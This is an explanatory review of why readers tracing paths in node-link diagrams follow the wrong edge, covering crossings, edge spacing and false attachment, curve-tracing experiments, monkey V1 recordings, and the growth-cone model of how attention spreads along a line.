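# Distractor edges and visual crowding as sources of path-tracing errors

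## What does it mean to follow the wrong edge?

A node-link diagram is a drawing of a network in which points or boxes, called nodes, represent things, and lines between them, called edges, represent relations. Subway maps, wiring diagrams and charts of who knows whom are examples. A path is a chain of edges that leads from one node to another, and path tracing means following that chain by eye. Dawson (2013), in *A Search Set Model of Path Tracing in Graphs*, gives the example of a medical investigator who uses a diagram of people and their known contacts to look for the shortest route by which a disease could have passed between two patients.

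Path tracing can fail in two ways. In a wrong-edge error, the reader switches from the edge they are tracing to another, or attaches the edge to the wrong node. In a search error, the reader follows every edge correctly but misses the correct path, for example because a shorter one exists elsewhere in the drawing. Both produce a wrong answer, and many experiments report them as a single figure.

An attribution graph is a node-link diagram of a language model's internals. Its nodes are features, roughly the concepts the model represents, and each edge has a weight that estimates how much one feature drives another. Researchers read chains of these edges as an explanation of the model's output, so misreading an edge adds a false dependency to that explanation.

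### Switching, drifting and false attachment

A small example drawing has nine nodes. A, B, C and D stand in a row from left to right, 80 millimetres apart, and edges join A to B, B to C and C to D. Node E is 5 millimetres below A and node F is 5 millimetres above B, so the edge from E to F crosses the edge from A to B in a long, flat X. Another edge runs from F to G, which is 5 millimetres above C. Node H lies on the line between C and D, but its only edge goes to G. Node J is far above the row and has edges to A and D.

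A reader who starts at A, reaches the X and continues along the other line arrives at F instead of B, an error called a switch at a crossing. The crossing angle, the smaller angle between two edges where they cross, is about 7 degrees here, out of a maximum of 90. *Edge-Path Bundling* (2021), which presents a method for merging edges into bundles, describes the ambiguity of shallow crossings as fundamental to graph drawing, since plain straight-line drawings have it too. The correct path can still be identified, because both edges are straight and only one of the lines beyond the crossing continues the line from A, but the reader has to distinguish it from a neighbour that points almost the same way.

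A reader can drift onto the wrong edge even where no edges cross. The edges B–C and F–G run side by side, and a reader going from B to C may slide onto F–G, the upper line, and end at G. The edge spacing is the perpendicular distance between the edge the reader is following and its nearest neighbour, here 5 millimetres. *A Coloring Algorithm for Disambiguating Graph and Map Drawings* (2014) gives different colours to edges that a reader might confuse. These include edges that never touch but are very close together and almost parallel, and edges that meet at a node at a small angle. Edges that meet this way are also almost parallel near the node, so the reader can set off along the wrong one.

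The edge from C to D passes through H. A reader who thinks C is connected to H has attached the edge to the wrong node, even though their eye never left the line. Sometimes nothing in the drawing could prevent this mistake, because one edge that runs underneath a node can look exactly like two edges that end there. *A Coloring Algorithm for Disambiguating Graph and Map Drawings* shows a case with three nodes in which it is hard to tell whether the outer two share an edge or each connect to the middle one.

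Dawson removed the ambiguity by putting a small white halo around each node. Edges that ended at the node crossed the halo, and edges that passed by left a visible gap. The participants had learned this convention, but false connections were still a common source of error. In three-dimensional drawings, a node in front of an edge can also suggest a connection that does not exist, according to user feedback in *Show Me Your Best Side* (2025).

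### Search errors

Suppose someone asks for the shortest path from A to D. A reader who correctly follows each edge from A through B and C to D will answer "three edges", which is wrong because the path through J has only two.

Huang (2011), in *Establishing Aesthetics based on Human Graph Reading Behavior*, used an eye tracker to record errors of this kind. In one drawing with 20 nodes and 32 edges, the shortest path between the two highlighted nodes had three edges and no crossings, but it ran far from the straight line between them. Fifteen of the sixteen participants first searched a four-edge path closer to that line. Some never found the shorter path, and three gave a wrong answer. Huang calls the preference for branches that head toward the target the "geodesic path tendency". Switching edges at a crossing on the correct path cannot explain the errors, because nothing crossed that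 path.

In a subtler case, Dawson saw three participants miss a turn. The correct path turned off toward the goal at an intermediate node, but they followed another edge that continued straight ahead. Every edge they followed was real, so this too was a search error, although the straightness of the line probably helped cause it.

How to improve a drawing depends on which error the reader makes. More space between B–C and F–G would help a reader who drifts, but not one who never looks at J.

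### Which question to ask the reader

Experiments on the readability of diagrams often ask for the shortest path between two marked nodes. The task is realistic, but a wrong answer can come from a switch, a drift, a false attachment or an incomplete search. In Dawson's study, twelve people worked through 144 drawings, each with 75 nodes and 150 edges, and looked for shortest paths of two to four edges. On average they answered 58.7 percent of the trials correctly, with individual scores ranging from 34.7 to 79.2 percent. Participants hovered with a pen over the nodes they were considering, so Dawson could reconstruct some of what went wrong, which is impossible when an experiment records only the final answer.

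Mooney, Miller and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress in Graph Drawings* that people identified shortest paths more accurately in drawings with lower stress, a measure of how badly the distances in a drawing match the number of edges between nodes. This helps when choosing a layout, but the accuracy score does not show whether people accidentally followed the wrong edge less often or searched better.

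Asking people to count the edges of a given path removes most of the search. Huang, Eades and Hong, in *Larger crossing angles make graphs easier to read* (2014), asked 22 people for the length of a path that a set of parallel edges crossed at various angles. *Exploring the Relative Importance of Crossing Number and Crossing Angle* (Huang and Huang, 2010) describes drawings of this type, each with one path of four to seven edges and separate edges that cut across it. With no rival route to consider, a wrong count suggests a slip at a crossing or a miscount. In an experiment with very small networks, Huang thought that participants had most likely miscounted or clicked the wrong button, and therefore analysed only the times. The other study in Huang, Eades and Hong's paper, with 37 people, used the shortest-path question, so the two studies do not measure quite the same ability.

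Curve tracing, a laboratory task from the psychology of vision, uses no network, so there are no branches to choose between or edges to count. In *Size invariance in curve tracing*, Jolicoeur and Ingleton (1991) showed people two curves that never crossed, with two dots on them, and asked whether both dots lay on the same curve. The straight-line distance between the dots was the same for every pattern of a given size, so people could not use it to work out the answer. Someone who strays onto the other curve will give the wrong answer, though someone who guesses will be right half the time. In the first experiment, participants were wrong on 6.4 percent of the trials with both dots on one curve and on 3.1 percent of the trials with the dots on different curves.

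The curves never crossed, so these figures are evidence about drifting but not switching. The counting task tests switching better because its edges cross. Neither task provides much evidence about false attachment, which occurs only when a node lies in the path of an edge.

### Response time and error rate

Experimenters usually record response time, from the appearance of the drawing to the answer, and error rate, the percentage of answers that are wrong. Both are needed because people can answer faster by being less accurate, so response times alone can make a harder task look easier. In their first experiment, Jolicoeur and Ingleton showed the curves to half of the participants for only 200 milliseconds and let the other half look until they answered. The group with the brief view tended to respond sooner. But when both dots lay on one curve, at the greatest distance along it, that group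 was wrong about 20 percent of the time, against about 5 percent for the other group.

The error rate also excludes slips that the reader corrects before answering. One of Dawson's participants went back and forth over the same false connection before realizing that the edge only passed the node, and then tried another route. When such a trial ends in the right answer, the only sign of the slip is a longer response time, which may also just mean that the reader was careful.

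Response time and errors depend on different properties of a drawing. Dawson used regression, which estimates the separate contribution of several factors, and found that the number of edges on the correct path was the strongest predictor of response time. But that number did not significantly help predict errors once the analysis also included how sharply the path bent and how many crossings lay on the routes people were likely to explore.

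A slow correct answer takes extra time and effort, but a fast wrong answer can go unnoticed. The medical investigator telephones the wrong contact and has no particular reason to look at the diagram again. Huang and Huang combine speed and accuracy in a score called visualization efficiency, which subtracts response time and self-rated mental effort from accuracy, all on standardized scales. The score is convenient for comparing layouts, but a drawing that causes quick mistakes can tie with one that people read slowly and correctly. Finding out whether nearby edges cause mistakes therefore requires looking at errors separately.

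### Distances on the page and at the eye

Crossing angle and edge spacing are hard to change independently. In the nine-node drawing, the edges A–B and E–F cross at about 7 degrees, and 10 millimetres past the crossing they are still only 1.25 millimetres apart. Lines that cross at a right angle separate much faster. Huang and Huang point out a related flaw in an earlier experiment on crossing angles, where the crossing edges were also closer together at smaller angles.

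Local edge density counts only the edges that lie in or cross the region around the path. A large diagram can be dense on one side and almost empty on the other, and the dense side need not affect a reader who is working in the empty one. Dawson's results for crossings, a related quantity, are consistent with this. The number of errors had almost no correlation with the total number of crossings in a drawing (0.03, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but it correlated strongly with the number of crossings on the routes that readers were likely to explore (0.68). However, Dawson added up the crossings over all of those routes, so the stronger correlation may partly reflect how much searching a problem demands.

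How large a gap appears to the reader depends on both its size on the screen and the viewing distance. Vision scientists therefore use visual angle, the angle an object spans at the eye, measured in degrees. An object of width *s* at distance *d* has a visual angle of 2 arctan(*s*/2*d*). Jolicoeur and Ingleton's smaller patterns were 65 millimetres wide and 930 millimetres from the eye, which gives 2 arctan(65/1860), or 4 degrees. At 500 millimetres, roughly the distance at which Huang's first group of participants sat from a laptop, the same pattern would span 7.4 degrees.

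The 5-millimetre gap between B–C and F–G spans 0.31 degrees at the longer viewing distance and 0.57 degrees at the shorter one. Leaning toward the screen widens every gap in degrees but doesn't change a 7-degree crossing angle. Eccentricity, the distance of an object from the point a person is looking at, is also measured in degrees. It matters for visual crowding, the failure to single out an object because of its neighbours.

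## How does the visual system follow one line among several?

A reader can take in a whole diagram at a glance but still need time to find where one of its lines goes. Psychologists measure that time with the curve-tracing task, which Jolicoeur, Ullman and Mackay developed in 1986. Their results suggested that people follow a line bit by bit, even when their eyes stay still. Neuroscientists later gave monkeys a similar task and recorded extra brain activity that travels along the line the animal is following. When a monkey picks the wrong line, the extra activity is on that line.

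### The curve-tracing task

In the 1986 procedure, as Jolicoeur and Ingleton describe it, a person looked at a small mark in the middle of the screen. Two curves that did not cross then appeared, along with two Xs. One X replaced the mark and lay on the central curve. The other lay either farther along the same curve, at one of four distances, or on the second curve. The person decided as quickly as possible whether the Xs were on the same curve.

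The straight-line distance between the Xs was constant, as in Jolicoeur and Ingleton's later experiments, and here it was 1.8 degrees. The experimenters drew winding curves that crossed an imaginary circle around the fixation point several times, and put the outer X at one of those crossings. The outer X was therefore equally far from the centre of gaze on every trial, however long the curve between the Xs was.

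People took longer to answer "same" when more of the curve lay between the Xs. The average tracing rate was about 40 degrees of visual angle per second, or 25 milliseconds for each degree of curve. If people could see at once which Xs share a curve, its length would make no difference. "Different" answers generally took longer than "same" answers, but they have no tracing distance because no curve joins the two Xs.

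Eye movements could not explain the delay, because the apparent tracing rate was the same whether the display lasted 250 milliseconds, which leaves little time to move the eyes, or up to 2,500 milliseconds. The task therefore isolates what a person can do within a single glance. Someone reading a large diagram also moves their eyes, and may have to find the line again after each movement.

The speed of 40 degrees per second is an average for one set of displays, not a fixed speed. When Jolicoeur and Ingleton doubled the size of their patterns, the curves became twice as long in degrees, but people took about the same time to trace them. This was true even when large and small patterns came in random order, so people did not need to prepare for a particular size. Jolicoeur and Ingleton suggest two reasons why people may trace larger patterns faster: the bends are gentler, and there is more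 space between the curves.

### A fast stage and a slow stage

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cerebral cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each neuron there responds to a small patch of the scene, its receptive field, and many respond best to lines at a particular angle. The brain therefore initially represents the edge from B to C in the nine-node drawing as separate fragments, and does the same for the edge from F to G, 5 millimetres above it. Roelfsema and Houtkamp (2011) proposed a theory of how the brain works out which fragments belong together in *Incremental grouping of image elements in vision*.

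The theory has two stages. In the fast stage, called base grouping, signals travel forward from the eyes to V1 and on to higher visual areas. Neurons across the whole scene respond at the same time, each to the feature it is tuned to. A V1 neuron may respond to a short line, while some neurons in higher areas respond only to a mouth, eyes and nose in the right arrangement. The brain can recognize a combination of features this quickly only if it already has neurons tuned to that combination.

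The visual system cannot have a neuron for every possible curve. If a line can go straight on, left or right at each of 20 steps, it could take about 3.5 billion (3^20) routes. *Recurrent neural networks that learn multi-step visual routines with reinforcement learning* (2024), which describes simulated networks that learned to trace curves, similarly notes that the number of possible curves grows exponentially with length, so memorizing all of them may be impossible. The brain can still represent a new curve as a pattern of activity across many neurons, each responding to one fragment.

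The slow stage, incremental grouping, joins these fragments. Neurons that respond to neighbouring fragments are connected if the fragments are likely to belong to the same object, for example because they touch or line up. A connection can pass on extra activity only when the drawing has already activated the neurons at both ends. In an example from Roelfsema and Houtkamp, this extra activity raises a neuron's response from 40 to 60 spikes (electrical pulses) per second. A neuron with nothing in its receptive field does not fire, so a gap in a line stops the extra activity from spreading.

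Suppose a reader starts at B and wants to know where the edge to its right goes. The neurons that respond to the fragment next to B start to fire faster, then those that respond to the next fragment, and so on until the extra activity reaches C. No neuron needs to respond to the whole edge, because if the first fragment belongs with the second and the second with the third, the first also belongs with the third, however far apart they are.

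The connections between neurons along B–C are open as soon as the drawing appears, but the reader does not yet know that B leads to C. Neurons receive information about the activity of other neurons, not about which connections are open, so the extra activity has to spread along the curve before the rest of the brain can use the information that B leads to C. A longer curve therefore takes longer to trace.

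A small change in one part of an image can affect how distant parts are grouped. Roelfsema and Houtkamp illustrate this with a pattern of small squares in which moving one square connects two others that were separate. In a diagram, one false link between B–C and F–G could in principle lead a reader to assign everything beyond it to the wrong edge. However, they acknowledge that their theory is not detailed enough to solve the general problem of how best to divide an image into objects. It explains why tracing takes time more clearly than it explains exactly when tracing will go wrong.

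### Why one smooth line can stand out but two cannot

Sometimes people see a long curve without tracing it. In pathfinder experiments, the screen is full of small striped patches at various angles, a few of which line up along a curved path. The path seems to pop out from the background. No single patch is enough to identify the path, so the visual system must be comparing the angles of neighbouring patches, and it appears to do this across the whole screen at once.

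Smoothness distinguishes a path from its background when only the patches on the path line up. If the background contains a second smooth curve, smoothness doesn't distinguish the two. The fragments of both curves activate their neurons, and the connections along both curves are open. The fast stage detects every piece of both curves but not which curve each piece belongs to. Roelfsema and Houtkamp illustrate this with a picture of fishermen whose lines are tangled. Every part of each line continues smoothly into the next, but a viewer has to follow one line to its end to see who will catch the big fish.

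Readers face the same problem in a node-link diagram. B–C and F–G are both straight and unbroken, so neither stands out as the correct edge. To find where one of them ends, a reader has to start from a node and follow it. This takes tens of milliseconds for a short line and hundreds for a long curve.

Familiar shapes can help the visual system tell which lines belong together. Roelfsema and Houtkamp cite an experiment by Vecera and Farah in which people judged whether two marks lay on the same letter or on two overlapping letters. They answered faster when the letters were upright than when they were upside down. The proposed reason is that neurons in higher areas recognize an upright letter and strengthen the response to its parts in lower areas. The edges of an unfamiliar network don't form a shape the reader already knows, so the reader probably doesn't get this help.

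### What happens in the brain during tracing

Roelfsema and Houtkamp base their account of the slow stage on electrode recordings from V1 in monkeys. The monkey kept its eyes on a fixation point while two curves and two larger circles appeared. One curve, the target, ran from the fixation point to one of the circles. The other, the distractor, led to the other circle but did not touch the fixation point. The monkey then had to look at the circle on the target curve.

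The experimenters could swap the target and the distractor by changing a small part of the display near the fixation point, without changing the piece of line in a neuron's receptive field farther out. Any difference in the neuron's response therefore had to come from how that piece was connected to the rest of the drawing.

V1 neurons began to respond about 40 milliseconds after the curves appeared. This early response was the same for the target and distractor curves, which is consistent with a stage that registers fragments without grouping them. After about 140 milliseconds, the response to the target became stronger. The increase came later for neurons with receptive fields farther along the curve, as expected if extra activity spreads outward from the fixation point.

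The delay depends on the experiment. In another set of recordings, the neurons again responded to the lines first, at about 35 milliseconds, and only later distinguished the curve the monkey had to follow. The average difference in their responses to the curves became reliable only after 235 milliseconds.

Roelfsema and Houtkamp also estimate that the extra activity takes an average of 50 milliseconds to pass from one receptive field to the adjacent one. If each field is 1 degree wide, the activity spreads at 20 degrees per second, half the average rate in the 1986 experiments. The comparison is rough because the species, curves and receptive field sizes differ. *Layer-specificity in the effects of attention and working memory on activity* (2017), a later study of V1 in monkeys, describes the speed of the spread as comparable to that of human tracing.

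The increase also appeared when the target and distractor crossed each other. Neurons beyond the crossing responded more strongly to the curve that continued from the fixation point, even though that curve now led to the opposite side of the display. So V1 can still distinguish the target curve from the distractor after they cross. However, the experiment used trained animals viewing two curves, so it doesn't provide an error rate for people reading a drawing full of shallow crossings.

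Neurons responded more strongly to the target curve at 56 of 96 recording sites and about equally to both curves at the other 40. Roelfsema and Houtkamp suggest that some neurons keep a reliable record of what is in the scene, while others mark the parts that belong to the object the animal is attending to. If that is correct, someone can follow the wrong edge while both edges look the same as before, and so see no sign of the mistake.

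For the monkey to answer, the result of the tracing has to reach an area that controls eye movements. Roelfsema and Houtkamp describe recordings from one such area, the frontal eye fields, where neurons responded to the circles at the ends of the curves. The neurons first responded when the circles appeared, and only later responded more strongly to the circle on the target curve. A slip during tracing would turn into a wrong answer at this step.

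### Does attention spread along the line or move along it?

Researchers can measure how fast neurons fire, but they have given two different accounts of how a person's attention follows the line. In the spreading account, attention extends from the start of the line until it covers the whole line. In the zoom-lens account, attention covers one stretch at a time and leaves each stretch as it moves to the next.

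Jolicoeur and Ingleton give a zoom-lens account of tracing, in which a process called a local operator examines a limited part of the display and shifts along the curve. The operator must stay small enough to contain only one curve, or it might start to follow the other. When the curves are farther apart, the operator can be larger and take larger steps, so tracing should be faster. The response times fit this account, but they do not show whether attention remains on the part of the curve that the operator has passed.

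Houtkamp, Spekreijse and Roelfsema (2003), in *A gradual spread of attention during mental curve tracing*, used colours to track people's attention as they traced a curve, because people notice the colour of something better when they are attending to it. If attention moves like a lens, this advantage should disappear from the beginning of the curve once the person is tracing the end, whereas if attention spreads, the beginning should keep its advantage. Houtkamp and colleagues concluded that attention spreads gradually from parts of the curve it already covers to parts that connect and line up with them, and that people finish the task once it covers the entire curve.

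In *Does attention move or spread during mental curve tracing?*, Crundall, Dewhurst and Underwood (2008) disagreed. In three experiments, they asked people to trace one of two intertwined lines to find the correct target. On half of the trials, they changed the drawing partway through and hid the change with a mask, a brief interruption of the display. The change reversed the correct answer and was usually near the top of the line, where tracing began.

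People found a change near the top harder to notice when it came late in the tracing than when it came early. Crundall and colleagues concluded that people had less attention available for the part they had already traced. This fits a moving lens of attention better than a growing trace that covers everything traced so far, which should make the change noticeable early or late.

Roelfsema's group defended the spreading account in a 2010 reply, and Roelfsema and Houtkamp kept it in their 2011 theory. Recordings from V1 strongly support it. Simultaneous recordings from three places along one curve showed the stronger response at all three at once. If attention moved along the curve like a lens, the response at the early places should have weakened once attention had moved on. *Layer-specificity in the effects of attention and working memory on activity* also describes activity that spreads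 until it has marked the entire curve.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. A line can keep a stronger response in V1 while the person has little attention left to compare its present shape with its shape a moment ago. The mask may also have disturbed the trace, in which case people would miss the change for a reason unrelated to ordinary tracing. The monkey recordings are good evidence that the marking lasts, but Crundall and colleagues measured whether people notice a problem on a part of the line they have already passed, which matters to someone reading a diagram.

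In both accounts, a reader starts at one point and follows what is connected to it, and longer lines take more time. A reader could go wrong under either account, because attention that reaches part of a neighbouring edge can continue along it. The accounts differ in how likely the reader is to recover, because if attention leaves the early part of the line, the reader is less likely to notice later that they took a wrong turn there.

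### When the wrong curve wins

People take more time on longer curves and also make more errors. The table gives the error rates from Jolicoeur and Ingleton's first experiment for trials with both dots on the same curve, averaged over pattern size and block order. One unit of distance was 2 degrees of visual angle on a small pattern and 4 degrees on a large one.

| Distance along the curve | Display stayed until the answer | Display lasted 200 milliseconds |
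|---|---:|---:|
| 1 unit | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| 2 units | 1.1% | 6.6% |
| 3 units | 2.2% | 9.8% |
| 4 units | 5.0% | 19.8% |

The last unit of curve added far more errors than the others. If each unit had carried the same small risk of a slip, the error rate would have risen by about the same amount at each step. Jolicoeur and Ingleton suggest that people who saw the display only briefly were tracing from a fading image, which became harder to use as they went on. That does not explain the smaller rise among people who could keep looking. Some of them may have slipped onto the other curve, and others may have given up before they reached the second dot.

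A person who slips onto the distractor may miss the second dot and wrongly answer "different", and so may a person who stops tracing too soon. Researchers can't tell from the button press alone which error occurred. Stopping early still gives the right answer when the dots are on different curves, which could partly explain why people made only about half as many errors on those trials.

Roelfsema and Spekreijse reported in 2001 that monkeys sometimes traced the wrong curve, and that activity in V1 predicted these errors. *A neuronal basis of iconic memory in macaque primary visual cortex* (2021) summarizes this line of research as showing that when a monkey selects the wrong curve, that curve produces the extra activity in V1. The neurons thus mark the curve the monkey chooses, even when it is not connected to the fixation point.

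The stronger V1 response to the distractor suggests that the mistake was already present in the animal's visual processing of the lines. If the monkey had traced the target correctly and then looked at the wrong circle by accident, for example because it prepared the wrong eye movement, V1 should still have responded more strongly to the target curve. This result is the most direct evidence that wrong-edge errors can arise during perception, and not only when the animal makes its response.

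It is harder to tell whether the extra activity in V1 causes the monkey's error or results from it. V1 might respond more strongly to the distractor and so lead the monkey to the wrong circle. Or the monkey might choose a circle for some other reason, such as a guess, and then direct its attention to the curve that leads there, in which case feedback from higher areas could produce the same extra activity. On correct trials, at least, the extra activity doesn't only reflect where the animal is about to look, because when the curves could cross, neurons near the fixation point responded more strongly to the target curve whichever circle it led to.

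The monkeys were also well practised. *Recurrent neural networks that learn multi-step visual routines with reinforcement learning* reports that training for such tasks takes weeks to months, with thousands of trials a day. The monkeys' errors are therefore unlikely to come from misunderstanding the task. But because they had so much practice and saw only two curves on the screen, their error rate is a poor guide to how often a person would make mistakes in a crowded diagram.

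Extra activity on the wrong curve is not enough by itself to determine where the error began. In the nine-node drawing, a reader who drifts from B–C onto F–G should have extra activity along the first part of B–C and the last part of F–G, while a reader who starts on F–G by mistake should have it only along F–G. Both readers arrive at G, and an electrode that records only from the far end of F–G would give the same result for both.

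## Why does a nearby line slow tracing, and how could it take over?

When a monkey traces the wrong line, the extra activity in V1 is on that line, but the recordings do not show how it got there. A small gap between the two lines is one possible cause. People and monkeys trace a line more slowly when another runs close to it. In the growth-cone model, this happens because the brain must take smaller steps to keep the lines apart. If a step is too large for the gap, the extra activity could spread to the neighbouring line, and tracing would continue there. Several experiments have measured the slowing, but the spread to a neighbouring line is still a hypothesis.

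### Tracing with a neighbour close by

Jolicoeur, Ullman and Mackay published a test of the effect of line spacing in 1991. As Jolicoeur and Ingleton describe it, many equally spaced parallel lines covered the screen, and people decided whether two dots lay on the same line. They took longer when the dots were farther apart, and the extra distance added more time when the lines were closer together. Difficulty finding the dots wouldn't explain this alone, because it should have added about the same delay at every distance.

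But on a straight line, a dot farther along is also farther away, so the experiment can't fully separate tracing from other effects of distance. Jolicoeur and Ingleton's own curves avoid this problem because the straight-line distance between the dots was constant for each pattern size. In four of their eight pairs of curves, one end of the distractor reached into the first bend of the target. In the other four, the distractor was just as close to the first two dot positions but stayed outside the bend. Response times rose fairly steadily with distance along the curve when the distractor was inside the bend, and much less steadily when it was outside.

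Two later experiments paired every target curve with both kinds of distractor and found the same difference. Jolicoeur and Ingleton propose that a distractor inside the bend forces people to trace that part in small steps, while a distractor outside lets them trace it faster. So the position of a neighbouring line can matter as well as its distance. Sharp bends also slow people down, but this matters less in most node-link diagrams because their edges are straight.

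### The growth-cone model

In *A Growth-Cone Model for the Spread of Object-Based Attention during Contour Grouping*, Pooresmaeili and Roelfsema (2014) proposed that the extra activity can spread in several visual areas, at about 50 milliseconds per receptive field. V1 neurons have small receptive fields and connect to neurons with fields close by. Neurons in higher areas have larger fields and connections that span greater distances. Spreading from one receptive field to the next takes roughly as long in a higher area as in V1, but it covers more of the line.

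The gap between the lines determines how far activity can spread along the target curve in each step. The model in *How the visual brain can learn to parse images* (Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema, 2026) predicts that activity spreads fastest in the area where receptive fields on the target curve almost touch the distractor. A larger field would contain both curves, so the neuron's response would not distinguish them. A smaller field would keep them apart, but the activity would need more steps to reach the end. Activity therefore has to spread through lower areas where the curves run close together, and higher areas can speed it up where they separate.

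The zoom-lens account of attention also predicts slower tracing near another line, so the effect of spacing does not settle whether attention spreads or moves.

### The bottleneck experiment

Pooresmaeili and Roelfsema recorded from V1 while monkeys traced a target curve and ignored a distractor. Mollard and colleagues describe the two curves as coming close together at a bottleneck, where the experimenters varied the size of the gap. A narrower gap delayed the extra activity in neurons with receptive fields on the target curve beyond the bottleneck, but not in those with receptive fields before it.

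The delay seems to arise where the curves are close and to carry over to every later part of the target. If the narrow gap had made the monkeys more cautious or the whole display harder to see, the activity should also have arrived late before the bottleneck, but it did not. In a diagram, a path with one tight stretch could therefore be slow to trace even if the average edge spacing is wide.

The experiment shows that a close neighbour delays tracing, but not that it causes mistakes. Beyond the narrow gap, the extra activity still appeared on the target curve, but later.

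### How a short tight stretch adds time

The estimate of 50 milliseconds per receptive field gives a simple formula for the time *T* that the activity needs to travel along a curve of length *L* through fields of width *w*:

*T* = 50 ms × *L*/*w*

A curve 8 degrees long takes eight steps through 1-degree fields, or 400 milliseconds. Suppose a distractor runs close to 2 of the 8 degrees, and only fields 0.25 degrees wide can separate the lines there. Those 2 degrees now take eight steps, while the other 6 degrees still take six. The total is 14 steps, or 700 milliseconds, and the quarter of the curve near the distractor takes more than half of that time.

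If the tight stretch lies between 3 and 5 degrees from the start, the formula also gives the pattern from the bottleneck experiment:

| Distance from the start | Arrival with a wide gap throughout | Arrival with a tight stretch |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 degrees | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| 4 degrees | 200 ms | 350 ms |
| 6 degrees | 300 ms | 600 ms |
| 8 degrees | 400 ms | 700 ms |

These field widths are illustrative and were not measured in the monkeys. The formula leaves out the time a person needs to see the drawing, find the starting point and press a button, so it predicts differences between response times better than the response times themselves.

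### Why viewing distance hardly matters

In the formula, the tracing time *T* stays the same when a viewer leans toward the screen, because the line's length *L* and its gap to the next line *w* grow by the same factor. The line covers more degrees of visual angle, but the wider gap lets the brain use larger receptive fields to trace it.

In the nine-node drawing, the edge from B to C is 80 millimetres long, and the edge from F to G runs 5 millimetres above it. A circle centred on B–C can be almost 10 millimetres wide before it touches F–G. If the receptive fields are about that size, the activity needs eight steps, or 400 milliseconds, to cover the edge. It needs eight steps whether the viewer is 930 millimetres away, where the edge spans 4.9 degrees and each field 0.62 degrees, or 500 millimetres away, where they span 9.1 and 1.15 degrees. Moving F–G to 20 millimetres above B–C would reduce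 the number of steps to two.

People traced large and small patterns in about the same time, which fits this prediction, although Jolicoeur and Ingleton varied the size of the patterns and kept the viewing distance fixed. In their third experiment, people responded slightly faster to the large patterns, averaging 821 milliseconds against 841 for the small ones.

Jolicoeur and Ingleton also kept the lines and dots the same thickness when they enlarged the patterns, whereas moving closer enlarges everything. The experiments don't show how much of the effect comes from the wider gaps and how much from the gentler bends.

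The calculation also assumes that the brain has receptive fields of whatever size the gap requires. If two lines are so close that even the smallest fields contain both, the reader should benefit from moving closer, because this may widen the gap on the retina enough for a small field to separate them. Receptive fields are larger farther from the centre of gaze, so a gap may be wide enough when the reader looks directly at it but too narrow at the edge of vision.

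### The same effect inside shapes

Jeurissen, Self and Roelfsema (2016), in *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans*, tested whether the growth-cone model also applies to shapes with an interior. People looked at a fixed point on one of two shapes and decided whether a second mark was on the same shape. The model predicts that attention spreads quickly through wide regions and slowly through narrow ones. For each point in a shape, Jeurissen and colleagues calculated the largest circle that fitted around it without touching the outline, and assumed that attention spread at a speed proportional to the circle's size.

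In the first experiment, 20 people saw two adjacent wedges. They responded fastest to marks in the middle of the wedge and more slowly to marks near its edges, even though all the marks were equally far from the fixation point. A model based on distance alone predicted equal response times, while the growth-cone model accounted for 86 percent of the variance in average response time between positions. In a control experiment, 11 people reported the colour of the same marks, and the distance to the edge had no reliable effect, so the edges were not simply making the marks harder to see.

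A second experiment, with 30 people, also varied the distance. The growth-cone model explained 72 percent of the variance, compared with 49 percent for a model based on distance alone. Each additional circle added about 22 milliseconds, and a later experiment with irregular shapes found 24 milliseconds. Both figures are about half the estimate for monkeys, but the comparison is loose because the circles were fitted inside shapes, not based on measured receptive fields. At 22 milliseconds per step, the 14 steps in the earlier example would take about 310 milliseconds instead of 700.

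The model did less well with realistic pictures. It explained 58 percent of the variance for scrambled cartoons that people could not easily recognize and 41 percent for intact cartoon outlines, more than the other models did. For cartoons with internal lines and for colour pictures, it was no better than the others. Jeurissen and colleagues calculated the circles only from the outlines, leaving out the colours, textures and lines inside. A large diagram also contains labels and colours, so the model may predict reading times less accurately for it than for two bare curves.

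Accuracy was 94 percent in the first wedge experiment and 93 percent in the second, and it did not reliably correlate with response time across the positions of the marks. People were slower at positions near an edge but not noticeably less accurate. With so few errors, a small effect could have gone undetected, but the results do not support the idea that positions that slow people down must also cause more errors.

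### How activity could spill onto the neighbour

If the extra activity always moves through receptive fields that contain only one line, a neighbouring line slows tracing but never causes a wrong answer. The growth-cone model can explain wrong-edge errors only if we also assume that the brain sometimes uses a field that is too large for the gap, or that the gap is too small for even the brain's smallest fields.

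Suppose a reader is following B–C, and the activity moves into a receptive field 20 millimetres wide that also contains part of F–G, 5 millimetres away. The neuron with this field fires faster when the activity reaches its part of B–C, and it sends feedback to neurons in lower areas whose smaller fields lie inside its own. Neurons whose fields cover only empty space stay silent, but those on F–G are already responding to that line, so the feedback can raise their response too.

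Once a few neurons on F–G have the extra activity, they can pass it to their neighbours just as neurons on the correct line do. The fragments of F–G touch and line up, so nothing farther along stops the activity before it reaches G. If the response to F–G then becomes stronger than the response to B–C, the reader will arrive at G. The reader would have drifted between parallel edges with no sense of jumping a gap.

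Mollard and colleagues call the unwanted spread of activity from a target to a distractor "spilling." The zoom-lens account involves a similar risk. Roelfsema and Houtkamp add that when several objects share a large receptive field, their features can mix, and suggest that this causes visual crowding.

Spill-over is only a proposed mechanism for wrong-edge errors. The extra activity recorded on the wrong curve is consistent with it, but could also occur because the monkeys started on the wrong curve. Recording from both curves on either side of a bottleneck could show whether the activity switches curves there. Spill-over also predicts more errors as the gap between the curves narrows.

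The error rates in Jolicoeur and Ingleton's experiments provide a weak test of that last prediction, since the curves were half as far apart in the small patterns as in the large ones. In the first experiment, people who saw the display for 200 milliseconds made errors on 11.4 percent of same-curve trials with small patterns and 9.4 percent with large ones, a difference that was barely statistically significant. People with unlimited viewing time showed no reliable difference, and in the third experiment size had no significant effect on errors in either group. The small patterns also had tighter bends, so even the difference in the first experiment may not be due to spacing.

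### A network that learned to trace at several scales

Mollard and colleagues built the growth-cone idea into an artificial neural network to test whether a network could learn to trace this way. Their network has four scales, and the receptive fields at each scale are three times as wide as those at the scale below. One group of units represents the drawing and determines which scales are usable, and a second group spreads the extra activity.

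The first group acts as a gate. Its units are active only if everything in their receptive field is connected and in line. If a large field contains both the target and the distractor, its unit stays off and activity can't spread through that field. The smaller fields inside it may each contain only one curve, so their gates stay open and activity continues in smaller steps. The gate also closes large fields where a curve bends sharply, so the network, like people, is slower on bends.

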